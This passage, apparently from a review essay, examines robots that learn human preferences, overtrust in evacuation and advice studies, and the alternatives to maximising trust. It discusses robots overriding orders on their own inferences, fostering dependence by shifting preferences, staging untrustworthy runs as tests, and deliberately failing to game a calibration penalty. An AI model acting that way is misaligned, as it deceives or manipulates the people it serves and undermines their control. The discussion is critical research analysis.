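The person knows what she wants, so if the robot shows her what it has inferred, she may be able to find a wrong inference more easily than the robot can. When the inference is wrong, useful feedback should make her trust the robot less until she has corrected it, although researchers often hope that showing her the inference will also raise trust.

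*Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several kinds of failure that damage trust. In an expectation failure, the robot does the right thing but surprises the user. In a design failure, the robot works as its designers intended, but they should have made it behave differently. The paper recommends explanations for both. An explanation of an expectation failure should reassure the user. But if a robot learned a false preference about height because its designers left out the laptop, the explanation should expose the mistake.

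Floyd and Aha (2017) designed a robot that explains why it changes its behaviour. If an operator redirected it to a new destination and it told her that it was speeding up because she had found it too slow, she could see at once that it had misunderstood her. In simulation, the explanations closely matched the operator's own assessment of the robot's behaviour. This shows how accurate the explanations were, but not whether they would raise a person's trust or help her find a mistake. The close match also means that the robot had made few mistakes to find.

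### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

The questions a robot asks can also show what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot that has learned to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that does not. The robot would learn about height from the person's answer, but she would probably think it was still unsure about stacking. If both paths stacked the dishes and differed only in height, she could see that it had already learned to stack them.

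Their robot gives each possible question a score:

score = information gain + λ × P(what the robot has learned | recent questions)

The probability is the robot's estimate of how strongly the person would believe in its actual state of learning after seeing the question, and λ sets how much this matters. The model assumes that people expect the options to resemble what the robot would do. If z lists the average and the spread of each feature in the robot's learned behaviour, and q lists the same quantities for the options in the question, then

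P(question | z) ∝ exp(−|q − z|²)

Suppose the robot has learned to place the dishes exactly on the stack but is unsure about height, with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. Two paths that both end on the stack, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, together have the same averages and spreads as the robot's estimates, so the exponential is 1. If the higher path ends 0.8 away from the stack, the average and spread of the stacking distance are both 0.4. The exponential falls to exp(−0.32), or 0.73, so this question reveals less about what the robot has learned.

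As the robot learns, it gains less information from further questions, and they increasingly serve to show the person what it knows. The proof of this assumes that her preferences don't change.

Habibian and colleagues tested whether people could tell what a robot had failed to learn. They secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, while letting it learn which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup. After 12 questions, the 10 participants rated how well the robot had learned each preference. When the questions were chosen only to inform the robot, participants were unsure about all three. When the questions were also chosen to reveal what the robot had learned, participants recognised that it had learned the shelf and the distance but not the cup.

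In a second task, the same people decided when the robot was ready to work by itself. The robot typically needed only two to four questions to learn their preferences. Participants stopped teaching the revealing robot after about six questions, but they answered all 12 of the other robot's questions and never chose to deploy it. In an earlier study with 10 other people, the revealing robot learned about as well as the other one.

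The researchers suggest that their method encourages people to trust robots, but the experiment measured understanding and willingness to deploy the robot, not trust. The planted fault was relatively easy to reveal because the robot remained uncertain about the cup. A robot that has confidently learned a false preference would show two options that both carry the dishes too high. The person might notice this, but she might assume the robot had a good reason for it.

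### Displaying the robot's current guess

In June 2026, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested feedback while people and a robot controlled an arm together. The robot used a camera and the person's joystick movements to guess which object she wanted, then combined her commands with its own. If it guessed wrong, it pulled the arm towards the wrong object. Twenty-five people tried the system without feedback and with four kinds of feedback:

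- a single box on a screen around the robot's current guess (sparse visual)
- boxes around all the candidates, with the robot's confidence in each (rich visual)
- a spoken name whenever the guess changed (sparse auditory)
- spoken names and confidence levels for the likelier candidates (rich auditory)

In a cluttered task of sorting objects for recycling, sparse visual feedback raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. No other kind of feedback had a significant effect. In a simpler shelving task, no feedback raised trust significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. But the difference for sparse visual feedback was nearly as large there (5.28 against 4.40), so the results are weak evidence that the benefit depends on the task. Participants also knew which version they were using, which may have influenced their ratings.

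The effects on control were more consistent. In both tasks, all four kinds of feedback increased the share of time the robot's guess was right and reduced how often the guess changed. The robot's method of guessing stayed the same, so people must have used the joystick differently. They may have noticed wrong guesses sooner or steered more clearly from the start. The study measured trust directly, but Belsare and colleagues did not ask people to identify errors, so there is only indirect evidence that feedback helped them spot mistakes.

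More detail did not reliably help. For shelving, 52% of participants preferred rich visual feedback, but for sorting only 16% did, and 48% chose the single box. Preferences about how to do a task may also be harder to display than a target object. A box can show that the robot is reaching for the bottle, but not that it gives too much weight to height. The robot would probably have to convey that by showing the person a motion, as Habibian and colleagues' robot did.

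The trust ratings also don't show whether feedback helped people calibrate their trust. Participants rated their trust once after using each version, so each rating covered both correct and wrong guesses. Separate ratings for each guess could have shown whether the box raised trust in correct guesses and lowered it in wrong ones. A display that raised trust in both would make people more likely to accept the robot's mistakes.

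## Why matching preferences does not make a robot trustworthy

Suppose a robot's inferences were always correct, so that it knew exactly how its user wanted each task done. The case for calling such a robot trustworthy has three steps:

1. People trust a robot that acts as they prefer.
2. A robot can learn what they prefer.
3. A robot that learns people's preferences and acts on them is therefore trustworthy.

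The first two steps show only that people will trust the robot. To conclude that it deserves their trust, we must also assume that the behaviour they prefer is safe, within the robot's abilities, and fair to everyone it affects.

Matching a person's preferences sometimes makes a robot safer. Someone who works beside a robot arm has good reason to want it to stay away from her face, and her corrections will make it safer. But Floyd and colleagues simulated an operator who let the robot hit obstacles as long as it arrived on time, and matching that operator's preferences does not make the robot safer. A good match does not make a robot more capable either, since Bhat and Shi's participants trusted the adaptive learner more but did not perform significantly better.

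People's reactions might still protect them if they stopped trusting a robot once it proved incompetent. Evacuation experiments have tested whether they do.

### Following a robot that has just failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led people to a conference room. With some participants, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the participants had come in through. All 26 followed it, including the half who had just seen it perform badly.

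Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports on 42 volunteers, some of whom saw the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. According to Wagner and colleagues, 27 of the 29 people who saw some kind of failure followed the robot or stood beside it in the emergency, as did all 13 who saw none. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

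These people may not have trusted the robot. When the researchers asked, 81% said that following it meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred this from what they had done. Many had not noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice. Others thought the smoke was part of the experiment. The results are good evidence that people can rely on a robot too much, but weaker evidence that they trusted it.

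Online experiments gave different results. In Wagner and colleagues' mazes, a single failure halved the share of people who chose to follow the robot in a simulated emergency. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) reports a larger online experiment, in which 480 people had 40 seconds to leave a simulated office. In some conditions, a crowd ran the other way.

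| Robot that leads people to an exit | Followed it, no crowd | Followed it, crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |

The robot's earlier mistake mattered much more when people could follow a crowd instead. Without a crowd, the share of people who followed the robot was 15 percentage points lower after a mistake, a difference that could be chance with about 60 people in each group. This may partly explain the result in the smoke-filled hallway, where people saw no crowd to follow and often overlooked the exit sign.

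Danger itself may also increase people's reliance on the robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people at risk may shift responsibility for the decision to the robot. Robinette's team likewise suspected that the robot had become an authority figure.

Later studies confirm that people readily follow robots in emergencies. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people, and 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation study in virtual reality and found that exit choices and trust levels closely matched those in the physical study. An immersive simulation can therefore reproduce what people do in a building. But following a robot to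 a real exit is not a mistake, so high compliance alone does not show overtrust.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people's reliance on worthless advice. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people briefly saw images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, they changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

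Participants did not know that the advice was random and never learned whether an answer was right. Deferring to the robot would have made sense if it had been right more than 72% of the time, and participants who thought it more intelligent deferred more. Participants may also have underestimated their own accuracy, since their average confidence in their first answers was only 55%. Either way, a robot that treated their agreement as approval would have learned that its random advice was good.

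### Testing for overtrust

Floyd and colleagues' inverse trust estimate ignores overtrust. To account for it, they suggest that the robot keep evaluating trust after it has found an acceptable behaviour, and occasionally behave in an untrustworthy way as a test. If the operator does not interrupt, the robot could tell her that she trusts it too much.

Warning the operator only after she misses two tests in a row might work for lateness. If she interrupts 95% of late runs, she would let one deliberately late run pass 5% of the time, but two in a row only 0.25% of the time, so the robot would rarely give her a false warning.

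Collisions are harder to test. To find out whether the operator would stop a dangerous run, the robot has to do something that is dangerous or looks dangerous to her. The speed-focused operator would let 95% of collisions pass because she doesn't mind them, and the robot would wrongly infer that she trusted its driving too much. The test can't distinguish overtrust from inattention or indifference, since any of them could explain why she didn't react.

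In the evacuation experiment, most participants who saw the robot take a roundabout route noticed the mistake but still followed it once there was smoke. An operator could therefore pass a test in calm conditions and still rely on the robot too much in an emergency. Telling her that the robot is faulty may not prevent this, since people followed it even after an experimenter had told them it was broken.

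### When a robot should depart from orders

A person can also give an order that does not serve her own preferences. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer the person's reward weights and then chooses the best action under those weights. They measured the difference as

autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's action − expected reward of the order

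They proved that this advantage is never negative for a robot that has a correct model of the person and plans with the average of the weights it considers possible. The advantage is zero only if the person always gives the best order. The proof covers repeated decisions that do not affect one another.

Suppose a hurried person prefers motion A to motion B by 2 points. With a rationality coefficient of 1, she orders B by mistake 12% of the time, so an obedient robot loses 0.24 points per order on average. A robot that knew her preference weights would lose nothing, but it would have to disobey 12% of her orders. A more careless person has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn from her because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

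A robot can wrongly override an order if its model lacks the feature that explains the order. Suppose three routes take 4, 6 and 8 minutes, and journey time is the robot's only feature. The operator orders the 6-minute route because it avoids a hospital entrance. The 4-minute route scores highest if the robot gives time a negative weight, and the 8-minute route does if the weight is positive. No weight ranks her choice above both others, so the robot overrides it and may drive past the hospital entrance.

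Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks relevant features disobeys more than it should and can do worse than a robot that follows every order. Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient, but it still does better than one that follows every order. The researchers therefore recommend giving the robot a more complex model, although extra features can also make a missing one harder to detect.

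Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect when a robot's model is missing a feature. A robot that chooses the weights under which the person's orders are most likely should nearly always obey her first order. If it calculates that it should disobey that order, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should do as she says. Since every real model of a person is partly wrong, they conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

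However, the autonomy advantage measures only the person's own reward, so a robot that departs from orders can correct the person's mistakes but not a reckless preference. If the speed-focused operator mistakenly orders the robot to drive slowly, it will drive faster regardless of what is in its way.

### People whose preferences the robot does not learn

Some of the people a robot affects never give it an order or a correction. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks of personalised robots, describes a household robot that adapts to one main user but also collects data about relatives and visitors. Because the robot moves around, unlike a fixed sensor, a visitor can't easily tell what it will record.

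The person who sets up a robot may not be the one who lives with it. In dementia care, a robot may put what it infers is good for a patient above what the patient asks for. The designer or the family may have chosen that goal with good intentions, and a nurse sometimes has to make the same judgement. But if the robot learns from the family's approval, it could become very good at pleasing the family while the patient objects. Andriella and colleagues add that some older adults find it infantilising to have a robot companion imposed on them.

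A similar problem arises when a robot gets a new user. The model fitted to the previous user may remain as the default settings, and the new user has no way of knowing why the robot treats her as frail or impatient. Andriella and colleagues recommend deleting or resetting personal models when a robot stops working with someone.

Even if a robot learns everyone's preferences, it still has to combine them. Suppose the two operators in the city share one robot and it adds up their rewards. The first gives time and clearance a weight of 1 each, so she prefers the direct route by 1.7 points. The second gives clearance a weight of 4 and prefers the detour by 2.2 points, so the detour has the higher total reward by 0.5 points.

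If both of the first operator's weights are doubled, she ranks every route as before, but she now prefers the direct route by 3.4 points, and it wins by 1.2. The robot cannot determine from her choices which weights are right, because it cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful choosing. A designer could scale everyone's weights to the same overall size, but this assumes that everyone cares equally. The operators could also take turns, or the one at greater risk could have a veto. Choosing among these options requires a judgement about fairness, which the designer cannot derive from data about individual preferences.

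Researchers who study AI values increasingly treat such conflicts as part of the problem. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. By that definition, a robot that perfectly suits its owner is only partly aligned.

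### Changing what people want

The planner that exploited reverse psychology changed what people did, as did the BAIT controller, which influenced drivers' beliefs. A robot can also change what people want, which may be the easiest way for it to raise its score.

For example, a care robot can either dress a man each morning or leave him to dress himself. At first, he rates a week of dressing himself at 3 points and a week of being dressed at 1. After two weeks of being dressed, he has lost practice and confidence, and he rates them at 0 and 6. The table shows the total over ten weeks.

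| Preferences used for scoring | Robot lets him dress himself | Robot dresses him |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the time | 30 | 50 |
| Those he had at the start | 30 | 10 |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 60 |

A robot that always serves a man's current preferences scores best by making him dependent. This is true even if the robot doesn't intend it and always judges correctly what he wants. Scoring the robot by his initial preferences removes the incentive, but if arthritis later made dressing painful and he asked for help, the robot would still give more weight to what he had wanted before.

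In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) study this problem in general, using a planning model in which the AI system's actions can change the person's reward function. They show that existing methods may systematically reward questionable influence. They also compare eight natural definitions of alignment and find that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. A robot that was not allowed to influence people's preferences could hardly do anything, since even good help changes what people want.

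Andriella and colleagues describe how real robots could harm people while satisfying their preferences. Too much help may cause people to lose skills and confidence. They cite a report of a care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. A therapy robot that aims to keep patients engaged may avoid difficult but necessary exercises. The usual measures of success, such as engagement and acceptance, would improve in each case, so the robot's own evaluation would not reveal the harm.

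A robot's influence on a person can be acceptable, rather than manipulative, if it serves her own goals, is open, and leaves her free to refuse. A rehabilitation robot that urges a patient to do a painful exercise may meet this standard even if she dislikes it at the time. Her immediate reactions would therefore be poor evidence of whether the robot had met it.

A physical body may strengthen such influence. In one experiment that Wagner and colleagues cite, people were willing to throw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the same robot gave the instruction by video. Andriella and colleagues report that patients followed instructions from physical robots more than from tablets. Other studies in their review found no significant difference in trust between a robot and a virtual character or a smart speaker.

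Holbrook and colleagues tested whether a robot's physical presence makes it more persuasive. About half of their participants received advice from a life-sized robot, and the rest received it from the same robot projected onto a screen. The physical robot seemed slightly more intelligent to participants, but they followed advice from both versions about equally. The researchers suggest that the robot's very human-like manner may have hidden any effect of its body. The evidence is too mixed to assume that a physical robot will always persuade people more than software would.

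### Preferences as evidence about a role

These problems have led some researchers to reject preferences as the target altogether. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role. On this view, a general assistant should act as a good assistant would, which may differ from doing whatever its user prefers.

They point out that common training methods for language models already work somewhat like this. The people who compare a model's answers usually apply standards such as harmlessness rather than choosing the answer they would like to receive themselves. The model learns an approximation of those standards from their choices. Their preferences are therefore fallible evidence about the standards.

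A care robot could show experienced nurses two ways of lifting a patient and ask which is better practice, instead of asking the patient which she likes. The robot could still use the noisy-choice model and Bayes' rule to infer the weights, which would then describe good nursing as the nurses see it.

One defence of preference learning is that the robot should aim for what people would want if they were well informed. The people in the smoke-filled hallway wanted to get out safely, so a robot that led them into a dark room would not be serving their preferences. This answers many of the cases of overtrust, but the robot cannot observe what someone would want if she knew more. The designer has to decide which information and reflection would count, which reintroduces the kind of standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. Aiming for informed preferences also does not help the bystander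 if a well-informed operator still doesn't care about her.

Another reply is that standards are too general to control a robot. Good nursing practice may require a robot to approach a patient gently, but the robot still has to learn details from her, such as whether she prefers it on her left or her right. This is a good argument for learning preferences within a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept it, because they reject preferences only as the final standard, not as a source of information.

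The strongest reply is that if professional standards override a patient's wishes, whoever writes and interprets those standards has power over her, and she may have little say in them. Preference learning at least gives weight to what she wants. A defender of role standards could answer that good care includes respecting a patient's choices. But the standards then have to specify when her choice is decisive, and professionals may disagree about this as much as patients do.

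### Alternatives to maximising trust

A designer can set fixed safety limits and let the robot learn preferences only within them. For the drive across the city, the robot might have to stay at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle. This rules out the direct route, which passes within 0.2 metres of a parked car, however much the operator values speed. She can still influence which of the remaining routes the robot takes. This approach protects bystanders more directly than the alternatives because it does not depend on the user noticing or caring about the danger.

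The limits have drawbacks. If they are too strict, they may stop the robot from doing its job, as when a padding of 2 metres left Floyd and colleagues' vehicle with no route. A hurried operator may also trust the robot less because it keeps refusing the route she wants. The limits cover only the dangers that the designer foresaw and the robot can detect. A limit on distance does not stop a care robot from making someone dependent, and a comparable limit on influence is hard to write.

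Another option is to aim for calibrated trust. The robot could receive a penalty such as

penalty = (person's trust − robot's actual success rate)²

If a person's trust is 0.9 and the robot succeeds 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.09. The robot can reduce it by improving or by lowering the person's trust. This removes the incentive to seek as much trust as possible, but the robot needs an accurate estimate of its own success rate in each situation, including unfamiliar ones. The formula also permits deception, since a robot could drop bottles on purpose to lower the person's trust. A robot that always fails and that nobody trusts has a penalty of zero. Calibration helps people judge how far to rely on a robot, but it doesn't make the robot safer or fairer.

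*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) proposes calibrating trust more honestly by having the robot stay aware of the person and be open about its internal processes. However, explanations can increase reliance when they should not. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot that explained itself, even when the explanation contained no useful information. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to believe the robot and assume that the person had forgotten, whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. Designers who use explanations to calibrate trust should therefore check that people rely on the robot less when it is wrong.

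Standards for the robot's role could cover matters that a distance limit or a trust score leaves out, such as when a carer should let a patient struggle with her buttons. They work best for a robot with one well-defined job. A household robot may be a cleaner, a carer and a companion on the same day, and the standards for these roles can conflict, as when someone tells the robot a secret that a good companion might keep but a good carer would report.

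A role can also make people trust a robot before it has shown that it meets the standards. Andriella and colleagues warn that people tend to defer to robots presented as therapists, tutors or carers, and may examine their advice least in the roles where the robots have the most influence. The robot in the smoke-filled hallway had its role written on its side. If a manufacturer gives a robot such a title, someone other than its users needs to test whether it can do the job.
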